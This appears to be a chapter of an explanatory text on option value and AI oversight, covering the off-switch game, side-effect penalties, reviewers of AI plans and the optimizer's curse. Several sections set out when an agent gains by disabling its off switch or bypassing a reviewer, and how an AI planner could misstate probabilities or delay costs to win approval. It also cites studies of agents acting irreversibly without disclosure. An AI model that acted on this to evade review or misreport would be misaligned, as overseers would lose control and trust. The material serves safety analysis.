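If an agent asks before deleting the original database, the reviewer doesn't have to catch the deletion. This works only if the agent has a reason to ask and no reason to go around the reviewer. Researchers have tried two ways to give agents a reason to ask. One is to make the agent unsure what people want, so that it can gain by letting a person decide. The other is to reward the agent for keeping later choices open, so that it will avoid closing them without cause.

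### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that can take an action worth U to a person. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it does not know whether U is positive or negative. The person does know. The robot has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass the person, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
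- It can propose the action and wait, and the person then either allows it or switches the robot off.

If the robot doesn't wait, it can only pick whichever of the first two choices is better on average, which is worth max(E[U], 0). If it waits, a rational person allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from waiting is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

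This is the QOV formula from the valley example, with U replacing the benefit of the preserved valley and 0 replacing the benefit of the developed valley. The same proof shows that the gain is never negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this result to the theorem that information never has a negative expected value. The signal here is the person's decision, from which the robot learns whether U is positive.

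In the database example, the gain from asking a reviewer who never made mistakes is 45, the same as from a perfect trial.

Waiting carries no penalty in the game, so the quasi-option value, the Dixit–Pindyck value and the value of the information are equal. If asking carries a penalty, the robot should ask only when the gain exceeds the penalty, which is the rule Dong and colleagues gave their agents.

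The game also assumes that the robot can't undo the action. If the person could undo it afterwards without any loss, acting first would be worth as much as asking, provided the person found out.

Standard AI designs miss this gain. An agent that maximises an uncertain reward behaves as if the reward were certain and equal to its average, as long as the agent cannot learn more about it. Henry criticised this averaging, but it does no harm when the agent cannot learn more. An off switch lets the agent learn more, because a person's decision to press it is evidence about the reward.

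### When the gain from asking disappears

If the robot already knows U, asking gains nothing, since both parts of the formula equal max(U, 0). The gain is also small when the robot is fairly sure whether U is positive or negative. If its estimate of U follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, asking gains 0.40 when the mean is 0, but only 0.08 when the mean is 1 and less than 0.01 when it is 2.

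People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a person who allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). A larger β means more mistakes, and mistakes are most common when little is at stake. Applied to the database plan, the model gives these figures:

| β | Sound plans wrongly stopped | Flawed plans wrongly allowed | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
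| 50 | 12 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 34.8 |
| 100 | 27 per cent | 5 per cent | 20.0 |
| 200 | 38 per cent | 18 per cent | 4.7 |
| 300 | 42 per cent | 27 per cent | −2.6 |

In the last row, a robot that cares only about the company's payoff should bypass the reviewer.

For a normally distributed estimate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they proved that:

Gain = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is how steeply the probability of permission rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's decisions depend on U. The second is what it would lose if the switch went off at random. The paper's example of a negative gain is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

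The two weaknesses are worse together. Suppose a reviewer catches every flawed plan but also stops 10 per cent of sound ones, and the agent estimates a 0.99 probability that its plan is sound. The agent then calculates an expected value of 96 for acting and 89.1 for asking, so it bypasses the reviewer. If the true probability is 0.85, acting is worth 40 and asking is worth 76.5. The overconfident agent loses 36.5 in expected value by bypassing a reviewer who would have caught any flaw in its plan.

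Making an agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants is also a poor solution. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait, but it produced less value because it got worse at choosing which action to propose. The loss grew with the number of actions available. The robot did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

They also noted that the model is limited because the person is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn U another way, it might do better to disable the switch, learn U, and then decide.

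### What each side knows

In the original game, the person knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot can then have a reason to disable the switch even if the person is fully rational. Suppose a migration would gain 100 if it works, but a reviewer thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of being flawed, with a loss of 300. The reviewer values the plan at −20 and will refuse it. The agent has tested the backup and knows that the loss from a flaw would be only 30, which makes the plan worth 61. If the agent cannot pass this on, asking for approval forgoes that 61. Better communication is the obvious remedy. The paper also warns that simple measures to encourage deference can backfire when each side has only part of the information.

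*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds penalties for asking and for checking. In one of its cases, an agent's request gives the person useful information if the agent asks only when it has private reasons for doubt. If it asks every time, its requests give the person no information, and the person may shut down a good proposal. Requiring an agent always to ask can therefore make each request less useful.

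*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps. The AI either acts or asks, and the person either trusts it or checks. The off-switch game is the special case with a single step, where the person always checks and can only permit the action or shut the AI down. In the extended version, the AI asks because of the rewards it has learned, not because it is uncertain about the person's goals. Such an AI may behave well, but the QOV formula doesn't explain why, and the proof that asking never loses value doesn't apply to it.

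### Rewarding possible future tasks

An off switch works only if a person is available to use it. The other approach, which grew out of the "side effects" problem, builds caution into the reward. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path.

The simplest approach is to reward the agent for being able to return to its starting point. This fails when the task requires an irreversible step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that a robot making an omelette has to break eggs, and after the first egg it loses no more of this reward by setting the kitchen on fire.

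They assumed instead that someone will give the agent another, unknown task in the same place. The agent earns an extra reward for how well it could do that task:

Extra reward in state s = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × V_i(s), where V_i(s) = E[γ^N_i(s)]

Each possible task i is to reach some state of the world. N_i(s) is the number of steps needed to reach that state from s, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, so V_i is close to 1 for a nearby goal and 0 for an unreachable one. F(i) is the probability of task i, set equal for all states. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. β is the weight on future tasks, set to the largest value at which the agent still did its current job.

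On its own, this reward gives the agent a reason to interfere. If a person is about to eat some sushi, any future task involving that sushi will become impossible, so the agent takes it away. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues counted the steps to each goal from the agent's current position and from the position it would be in had it done nothing, then used the larger number. The agent therefore gains nothing by preserving an option that would have vanished anyway.

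They tested the idea in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares. In one, sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a diner. In others, the agent has to get past a vase or a box, or collect coins with two or three boxes in the way. The table gives the average number of interferences (for the sushi) or side effects per attempt:

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
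|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no comparison | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Same, approximated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method worked perfectly on smaller problems but ran out of memory with three boxes. The approximation can handle larger problems, but its errors grow with problem size. The proof that the comparison removes the incentive to interfere covers only worlds without chance events. The designer also has to define "doing nothing", and the right definition is not always obvious.

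### Penalising changes in attainable value

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, had already proposed a penalty based on a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal i, let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward the agent could still collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent maximises:

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

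R is the ordinary reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how far R might be wrong. The method avoided side effects even though they generated the auxiliary goals at random, and five goals were enough. Their explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes with the ability to achieve others, so an agent that preserves its ability to achieve a few arbitrary goals also preserves its ability to achieve the ones people care about.

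They used five gridworlds. The agent should not push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, stop a pallet on its way to someone, or rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back. The full method passed all five tests, and the altered versions show what each part contributes:

| Version | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |
| Penalty only for losing abilities | Off switch |
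| Comparison with the starting state | Off switch, pallet |
| Comparison with never having acted | Vase |
| No model for looking ahead | Off switch |
| Full method | None |

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that escapes being switched off becomes more able to achieve almost any goal. The model-free version fails because it looks only one step ahead. An agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch on the next step, so disabling it now seems to change little. With the discount factor used, 0.996, the penalty is 1 when it should be 250.

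λ is also hard to set. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal and pays the full penalty of λ for a reward of 1. If λ is above 1, it never finishes a task.

The two groups disagree about what to compare the agent's actions with. Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, so an agent that has saved a vase has no reason to break it again. Krakovna and colleagues objected with the case of an agent that opens a door on its way to a shop, so that the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent is not penalized for leaving the door open. They therefore recommended a comparison with never having acted, the version that failed the vase test. The agent should leave the rescued vase alone and should close the door, but the only difference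 between the cases is that people want the first effect and not the second, and neither comparison includes that information.

### How these rewards differ from quasi-option value

The sum in the future-tasks reward resembles the first half of the QOV formula because it averages the best the agent could do on each possible task once it knew which one it had. But the probabilities come from assuming that every state is equally likely to be the goal, not from an estimate of what people will learn or need. The reward also lacks the second half of the formula, which subtracts what a decision-maker could achieve without the news, so it gives the agent credit for options that no news would lead anyone to use.

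Suppose an agent can free disk space by deleting either an old log file or the customer records, and either deletion would rule out one of 1,000 possible tasks. The future-tasks reward falls by the same amount either way. Keeping the log is worth 0.01 if there is a 0.1 per cent chance that someone will need it and its absence would cause a loss of 10. Keeping the records is worth 150 if there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will need them and their absence would cause a loss of 300.

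The penalty on attainable value departs further from the theory because it also applies when the agent gains options, and an extra option never has negative value to the person who holds it. Penalising gains makes sense only because the options belong to the agent and people may not want it to have them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticises both methods because the futures they protect are the agent's own. It proposes a constraint that first rules out harm to the person in the agent's care. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent's ability to carry out later tasks mattered much less than the car rental firms' ability to find their bookings.

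Both methods have the advantage that nobody has to estimate probabilities or list the outcomes worth protecting. But the evidence that arbitrary goals are a good substitute comes from small grid rooms, where most goals need the same floor space. In an office full of files, goals are much less closely linked.

### Later versions for language models

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the attainable-value penalty to language-model agents. They saw three obstacles: the designer must calculate the best achievable reward for every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to choose λ, and gets no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. They replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models. The penalty is the total difference between the scores for an action and those for a cautious default. After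 each action, λ changes according to the rule:

New λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is between 0 and 1, α is the harm rate the designer will accept, and η is the step size. With α and η both at 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01.

This was tested in text adventure games whose scenes carry labels for unethical choices. In one game, an agent without a penalty made avoidable unethical choices 21.5 per cent of the time. With a target of 15 per cent, the rate fell to 12.7 per cent and the agent lost no reward. With a target of 5 per cent, it lost about a quarter of its reward.

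Overman and Bayati note that the method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to very rare catastrophes. This is a serious limit for irreversible steps, because λ rises only after a loss. If an agent deletes a company's only database, becoming more cautious afterward won't restore it. The scores also need not measure options, so the method keeps the form of the earlier penalty but not its purpose.

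*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) is closer to Arrow and Fisher, whom it cites. It considers an agent that stores a summary and can also keep a route back to the original source, such as a link. The route is worth keeping if the expected value of using it exceeds the cost of keeping it. Suppose keeping a link costs 1 and reading the source costs 5. There is a 20 per cent chance of a later question on which the source would save 30, and otherwise it would save only 2. The agent would read the source only in the first case, for a net saving of 25, so the link is worth 0.2 × 25 = 5, which is more than the cost of keeping it. Unlike the future-tasks reward, this calculation assigns no value to the link in cases where the agent would ignore it.

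### Do language-model agents prefer reversible steps?

An agent could behave as the theory recommends without any special reward if its training had taught it to be careful when information is missing. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned incomplete results, so a second item matching the user's request might be hidden. It then repeated some of these tests on 13 agents, replacing the irreversible action with a reversible one. Under one form of incomplete result, four agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. For three, the increase was 29 to 38 points when the tool's documentation said it cut results short.

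Those agents do respond to reversibility in the direction the theory predicts. But a reversible action keeps the choice open only if someone learns of a reason to reverse it. When the tool returned one page of results, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the problem in at most half of those cases. A user who doesn't know about the second match will not undo the action, so in practice it is close to permanent.

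Disclosure can also come too late. When the irreversible action was a cancellation, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63 per cent of the cases where it acted on one page of results, but only after cancelling. In *AgentAbstain*, leading models similarly cancelled flights before checking for a replacement.

Some agents in the first study asked questions when nothing was uncertain, yet still acted on incomplete results at their usual rate. An agent that asks more often therefore does not necessarily ask when the answer matters. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) found that none of its trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when the request was ambiguous. It concludes that models need examples of good questions as well as examples of mistakes.

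*HarvestBench* (2026) directly measures how much fuel an agent will use to avoid killing animals that its instructions never mention. It tests concern for a known harm, and an agent could do well on it without valuing open options at all, because waiting would reveal nothing new.

Other designers leave the agent's values alone and control when it may commit. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes classes that describe how reversible each action is. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, already lets a tool's provider label it as destructive, but the label is only advice. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes stricter software that lists the evidence each committing action requires, postpones the action while any is missing, and tells the agent what to look for, up to three times for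 the same target. This makes the agent learn during the delay, which a ban on irreversible steps alone doesn't do. But the software checks only whether the evidence is complete, so it also postpones actions when nothing the agent could find would change the decision.

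## Where does option value set the wrong price?

Quasi-option value gives no weight to news that couldn't change the decision, unlike software that waits until the evidence is complete. It can therefore be zero even for a plan whose harm would be permanent.

### Permanent harm with nothing to learn

Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete a company's old letters, which would save 10 in storage costs. There is a 1 per cent chance that the company will need the letters for a lawsuit decades from now and will lose 600 without them. The expected loss is 6, so the deletion is worth 4. Nothing the reviewer could find out in the meantime would show whether the lawsuit is coming, so the QOV is zero. The reviewer should approve the deletion, even though nobody could get the letters back.

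Li would hold this deletion to a higher bar because it is irreversible. If the reviewer borrowed McDonald and Siegel's rule of thumb and required the benefit to be twice the cost, the deletion would be rejected, since its benefit of 10 is less than 12, and the company would forgo a net benefit of 4. Li also cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, whose "heuristics of fear" (1979) holds that people should give disproportionate weight to catastrophic outcomes when consequences are irreversible. Someone might accept this principle for moral reasons, for example because the people who would bear the loss have no say in the decision. But it doesn't follow from the models of Arrow and Fisher or Dixit and Pindyck, in which irreversibility raises the bar only by what a decision-maker could gain by delay.

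Permanence affects the payoffs. At 4 per cent interest, a loss of 10 a year has a present value of about 45 if it ends after five years and 250 if it never ends. If the permanent loss also grows by 2 per cent a year, as it might for a landscape that becomes scarcer, its present value is 500. An analyst who counts only the first five years and relies on option value to cover the rest will understate the permanent loss by more than 200 when there is nothing to learn, because option value is then zero.

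The best reply is that "nothing to learn" is a forecast. In the valley example, developing now was worth 60, and preserving was worth 50 without the signal and 72.5 with it. If the planner thinks the signal might arrive, preserving is worth 50 plus 22.5 times the chance that it does, so the planner should wait if that chance is above 44 per cent. This justifies requiring more of an irreversible choice when news might come, but not merely because the choice is permanent.

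### Outcomes that are not on the list

The QOV formula averages over a list of outcomes, so it leaves out anything the planner hasn't thought of. Suppose the planner believes the preserved valley will later be worth either 30 or 40. Development pays 45 later, so learning which value is right wouldn't change the decision, and the QOV is zero. The planner develops and gets 60.

If there is also a 2 per cent chance that a plant in the valley yields a drug worth 1,000, preserving is worth 54.3 without the signal and 64.1 with it. The signal adds value because the planner would still develop in the other 98 per cent of cases. The QOV rises from zero to 9.8, and waiting becomes better than developing now. In the PocketOS case, a reviewer who listed only "the command fixes the mismatch" and "the command breaks staging" would have had no reason to find out what else the volume held.

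A planner can add a catch-all outcome without describing it. The calculation needs only its probability, its size and the chance that waiting would reveal it. But these are guesses, and unforeseen events can also harm someone who waits. A fire might destroy the plant before anyone studies it. A catch-all outcome can therefore support acting or waiting, depending on the numbers the planner chooses.

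### Unknown probabilities

Even with a complete list, the planner may not know the probabilities. Economists call this ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight, and use "risk" for cases where the probabilities are known. In Daniel Ellsberg's standard example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn. Economists often model this caution by giving the decision-maker a range of probabilities and assuming that they judge each choice by the probabilities in that range that are worst for it.

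Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, applied this rule to a firm deciding whether to build a factory for a patented product. Their simplest example has the same structure as the widget factory, where the price will rise to 150 or fall to 50. With the widget figures, their method gives these values:

| Lowest chance of a price rise that the firm takes seriously | Building today | Waiting | Gain from waiting |
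|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 | 386 | 86 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 309 | 109 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 232 | 132 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 155 | 155 |

Ambiguity strengthens the case for waiting, in line with the bad news principle. Risk does too, but it makes the opportunity more valuable, whereas ambiguity makes it less valuable. If the price had an equal chance of being 170 or 30, waiting would be worth 486.

Nishimura and Ozaki also let profits move as a random walk, as McDonald and Siegel did with project value. A cautious firm then uses the lowest growth rate it considers possible. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, a volatility of 0.2 and no growth, the firm should invest when a year's profit reaches 8 per cent of the cost. If it thinks profits could shrink by as much as 2 per cent a year, it should wait until they reach 9.5 per cent. Yet the required project value, as a multiple of cost, falls from 2.0 to 1.6,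 because the firm also uses the lower growth rate to value the project. The multiple is therefore hard to interpret without the assumptions behind it. *Real Options Analysis* criticises practitioners' contradictory methods of applying the theory for typically leaving those assumptions unstated.

Ambiguity can also make a firm invest sooner. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004) gives an example in which a project costs 145 and is worth 100 today. Its value rises or falls by half in each of the next two periods, and the investor multiplies a payoff one period away by 0.2. If the value rises to 150, investing gains 5. An investor who is sure that the chance of another rise is one half values waiting at 8 and waits. One who fears that the chance may be only one quarter values waiting at 4 and invests.

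The two results differ because of what remains uncertain after the firm invests. In Miao and Wang's example, the investor collects the project's value at once, so only waiting is ambiguous. Nishimura and Ozaki's firm still faces unknown profits after it builds.

Miao and Wang derived formulas for both cases, which we can compare using invented figures. Each year the firm sees a number between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely, and it multiplies next year's payoffs by 0.9. In one version, the project costs 50 and pays that number once. In the other, it costs 500 and pays the number this year and a newly drawn one every year afterwards. The NPV rule says to invest above 50 in both. The firm gives some weight to the possibility that its beliefs about future numbers are wrong, and in that case it assumes they will be zero:

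| Weight on being wrong | Lowest number at which to invest, single payment | Lowest number at which to invest, yearly payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| 0.05 | 75.6 | 83.8 |
| 0.10 | 75.1 | 95.7 |
| 1 | 50.0 | Never invest |

In the last row, the firm has no confidence in its beliefs, so it returns to the NPV rule, calculated on the worst case. Waiting has no extra value because the firm expects nothing good to come of it.

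The same distinction applies to the database plan, which gains 100 if it is sound and loses 300 if it is flawed. If the reviewer thinks the probability that the plan is sound could be as low as 0.7, then in the worst case approving now is worth −20 and running the trial first is worth 45, so the reviewer should run the trial. Suppose instead that the reviewer is sure this probability is 0.85 but fears that the trial may catch only 10 per cent of flaws. In the worst case the trial then adds nothing, and if it costs anything the reviewer should approve the plan now.

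There is some evidence of this outside the laboratory. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, Izhakian and Yermack found that executives hold their stock options longer when the share price is volatile but tend to exercise them early when ambiguity is high. This fits the single-payment case if the executives sell their shares as soon as they exercise, since selling ends their uncertainty about the price.

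Often the reviewer doesn't need an exact probability. If the trial costs 10, it is the best choice for the database plan whenever the probability that the plan is sound is between 0.47 and 0.92. The worst-case rule also doesn't account for outcomes missing from the list, since Nishimura and Ozaki assume that the same events are impossible under all the probabilities a firm considers.

### Very large, very rare losses

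The random-walk model makes sudden crashes almost impossible. With a volatility of 0.2 and no growth, a project's value has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of ending the year at less than half its starting value. The chance of losing at least 80 per cent is about one in a thousand trillion. McDonald and Siegel allowed for a sudden collapse to zero, but even then the firm loses no more than it invested. By contrast, a company that deletes the wrong database can lose many times what the plan was meant to gain.

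The widget firm is also indifferent to risk. Pindyck assumed that investors could diversify away all the factory's risk, so that only the average payoff mattered. A company with one database can't diversify its risk away. Suppose the company is worth 1,000 and a plan has a 95 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 900. On average the plan gains 50. But if the owner's utility is the logarithm of the company's worth, a standard way to model risk aversion, the plan is as bad as a certain loss of 24. The reviewer can allow for this by measuring the payoffs in utility.

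It is harder to allow for a very large loss whose tiny probability decides the answer. Suppose the database deletion also carries a small chance of bankrupting the company, at a cost of 100,000, by destroying records that the law requires it to keep. The trial can't detect this risk. Running the trial and approving plans that pass is worth 59.6 if the chance is 1 in 10,000. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, this policy is worth −12, and the reviewer should reject the plan outright. A reviewer would need to see about 3,000 similar deletions without a bankruptcy to be 95 per cent sure that the chance is below 1 in 1,000.

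Li concludes that optimisation is the wrong approach when the loss from an error is unbounded and unrecoverable. Taken literally, an infinite loss would rule out every plan with any chance of causing it, usually including waiting, so the calculation couldn't rank the choices. With a finite loss, the calculation still works but depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

A cap on the probability of disaster, like the database reviewer's 5 per cent, has the same problem when the chance is 1 in 1,000. Reducing the size of the loss avoids it, because if the company archives the required records before the agent deletes anything, the plan is safer whether the chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

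### Estimates from the plan's author

The analysis so far assumes that the reviewer has honest inputs. If an AI planner supplies them, it can change how much option value the reviewer counts against an irreversible plan, either because it is overconfident or because its training rewarded it for getting plans approved.

A small error in the planner's reported probability can lead the reviewer to skip a worthwhile trial. The QOV for the database plan is 27.5 when the probability of a sound plan is 0.85, and it falls to zero at 0.96. If the true probability is 0.85 but the planner reports 0.97, the reviewer approves without a trial, which loses 22.5 on average if the trial costs 5. The planner could get the same result by reporting that each day of delay costs 30 instead of 5, or by claiming that no test could reveal a flaw. An option price may even make the problem worse, because the planner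 can then get approval by misstating the value of waiting as well as the value of the plan.

The reviewer can compare the planner's past estimates with what happened. If plans the planner rated 0.97 were sound 85 per cent of the time, the reviewer should use 0.85. With only 40 past plans, this figure will typically be off by about 6 percentage points, which puts the QOV between 12.5 and 42.5. That range is too wide to set a precise charge, but even its low end justifies a trial costing 5.

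Such a record helps less with flaws that do no visible harm for years, because the reviewer will have counted the plans with those flaws as sound. The cost of waiting is easier to verify, since the people who need the migration can say what a day's delay would cost them.

### Choosing the best of many plans

An estimate can be too high even if the planner is unbiased. An AI system can easily draft many plans and submit the one with the highest score. That plan probably scored highest partly because its errors happened to be favourable. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof:

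1. The chosen plan has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the plan that is truly best.
2. The chosen plan's true value is at most that of the truly best plan.
3. So the chosen plan's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the truly best plan's estimate does. That second error averages zero if the estimates are unbiased, so the average error for the chosen plan is zero or positive.

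The error grows with the number of competing plans. If the plans are all equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three plans and 1.54 with ten. With 30 plans, the average is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

The average overestimate shrinks if some plans really are better than others, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revises their figures for three plans of unequal value, which a simulation error had affected. When each plan is better than the next by one standard deviation of the estimation error, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22. When the gap is two standard deviations, it is 0.21, not 0.05.

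Suppose an agent drafts ten versions of the database migration. Each has a true probability of 0.85 of being sound, but the agent's estimates are independent and equally likely to be 0.97 or 0.73. The highest estimate will be 0.97 in all but 1 in 1,024 cases. The reviewer then sees a plan that seems worth 88 but is worth 40. Subtracting the correct charge of 27.5 still leaves 60.5. A reviewer who calculated the charge from the reported 0.97 would get zero and skip the trial.

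The same bias could decide the first section's choice between the irreversible plan that scored 10 and the flexible one that scored 8. If the 10 is the highest of ten estimates for equally good plans, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 2, that plan is worth about 7 on average. If the flexible plan was the only one the agent estimated, and its 8 is unbiased, it is the better choice even before any penalty for irreversibility.

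Errors that the plans share don't inflate the winner's score in this way. If all ten drafts assume that a backup works and it doesn't, every estimate is too high, but picking the highest adds nothing to the error. Generating more drafts won't reveal the mistake.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what the decision-maker already believes about such plans. For normally distributed values, the corrected estimate is:

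Corrected value = m + (estimate − m) × s² / (s² + e²)

Suppose the true values of plans of a given kind average 40, with a standard deviation of 20. A reviewer can correct a plan's score by moving it toward that average, and further when the score's error is larger. A plan that scores 90, with an error whose standard deviation is 40, has a corrected value of 50. A plan that scores 80, with an error whose standard deviation is only 10, has a corrected value of 72, so the reviewer should prefer it. If the prior beliefs about the average and spread are right, plans chosen by corrected value will on average be worth that value.

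Ben-Haim asks where these beliefs are supposed to come from. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar 2007 paper, notes that both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate m and s from the whole group of plans. For an AI planner, that group could include every plan it drafted, but only if the reviewer also sees the rejected ones.

### Options that nobody uses

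Every option value assumes that someone will later make the right choice. Adner and Levinthal argued in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004) that firms often don't, because exploring a project changes what the firm could do with it. A firm that starts developing a drug for one disease may find hints that it treats another. It then has no clear point at which to stop, because there is always a new use to try. Adner and Levinthal concluded that a series of investments is not in itself a real option. Tewari summarises their conditions for a real option as a credible right, a limited loss and a meaningful later decision.

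In the two-stage widget factory with a price of 200 or 0, starting now was slightly better than waiting (582 against 574), but only because the firm could still abandon the factory. If managers spent the remaining 700 whatever the price, starting now would be worth only 264. Even a 3 per cent chance that they would finish the factory after the price fell to 0 makes waiting better.

Other management scholars replied to Adner and Levinthal in the same journal. In *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) answered that the replies had treated the difficulty as a simple problem of implementation. Strict stopping rules make a firm's projects behave more like options, but the same rules would end the drug project before anyone followed up the second disease. A firm therefore has to choose between limiting its losses and using what it discovers. This objection is weaker for the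 database plan, where the trial answers a question the reviewer chose in advance.

The QOV also depends on that reviewer acting on the answer. If they approve some fraction of flagged plans anyway, the QOV falls by the same fraction. Overriding 64 per cent of the flags reduces it from 27.5 to 9.9, so a trial that costs 10 is no longer worth running.

Laboratory experiments suggest that people learn to wait but start out too impatient. Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009), in *Learning to wait*, gave subjects an investment opportunity that could expire at any moment and whose value moved randomly. The best policy was to invest once the value exceeded the cost by a set premium. *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options* (2007), an earlier version, describes 69 subjects who each played 80 periods. When the best premium was low, subjects invested at close to the best point on average. When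 it was medium or high, they invested too early, though subjects with a higher best premium did wait longer. By the last 20 periods, these subjects were approaching the best policy.

In *Learning to hesitate* (Descamps, Massoni and Page, 2021), subjects who could gather information before choosing gathered too much when they needed only a little and too little when they needed a lot. According to the 2019 working paper, these mistakes cost them 10 to 25 per cent of what they could have earned. Requiring the same extra benefit from every irreversible step wouldn't correct both mistakes, since it would push people to check more even when they already check too much.

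These experiments used simple games with clear feedback. Reviewers rarely find out whether a plan they rejected would have worked, and may take years to discover that one they approved was flawed, so they probably learn more slowly than the subjects did.

### Plans that share one safeguard

A reviewer who prices each plan separately can get every price right and still approve a bad combination. Suppose a database migration comes with a working backup, so a flaw would cost 30 and the plan is worth 80.5. Another agent proposes to delete that backup, which saves 5 in storage and is harmless while the original database exists. Priced separately, the two plans add up to 85.5. But if both are approved and the migration is flawed, the company has neither copy and loses 300. Together the plans are worth only 45, so whichever comes second should carry an extra charge of 40.5.

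Plans can also use up a safeguard without touching it. Suppose several agents migrate separate databases on the same night, each with a 0.15 chance of a flaw. The company's engineers can restore only one database before the morning, so a first failure costs 30 and any later one costs 300. The table gives the expected loss from a flaw in each plan, if the plans run in order and the earlier ones had no trial:

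| Place in the queue | Chance that the engineers are already busy | Expected loss if flawed | QOV of a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 71 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 105 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 159 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 237 | 20.0 |

If option value were calculated separately for each plan, all ten would look like the first and none would get a trial. The correct option value for the tenth plan depends on the other nine, which aren't included in its description.

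Sharing a safeguard doesn't always cause this error. Suppose one backup server protects all ten databases. It has a 5 per cent chance of failing, and otherwise it can restore them all. Each plan's expected loss from a flaw is then 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 300 = 43.5, and adding these losses gives the right average total for the group. If the server failed, the losses would come together, which matters to a company that can't survive several at once, but a reviewer concerned only with averages can assess each plan separately.

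To avoid the error, the reviewer needs a list of the safeguards each plan relies on and has to recalculate after every approval. Limiting how many plans can depend on one safeguard at a time may be simpler. If the engineers can restore one database a night, running one migration a night keeps the loss from any flaw at 30, and none of the plans needs a trial. The tenth migration then finishes nine days late, which is worth accepting only if the total loss from the delays is smaller than the loss from the trials and failures they prevent.
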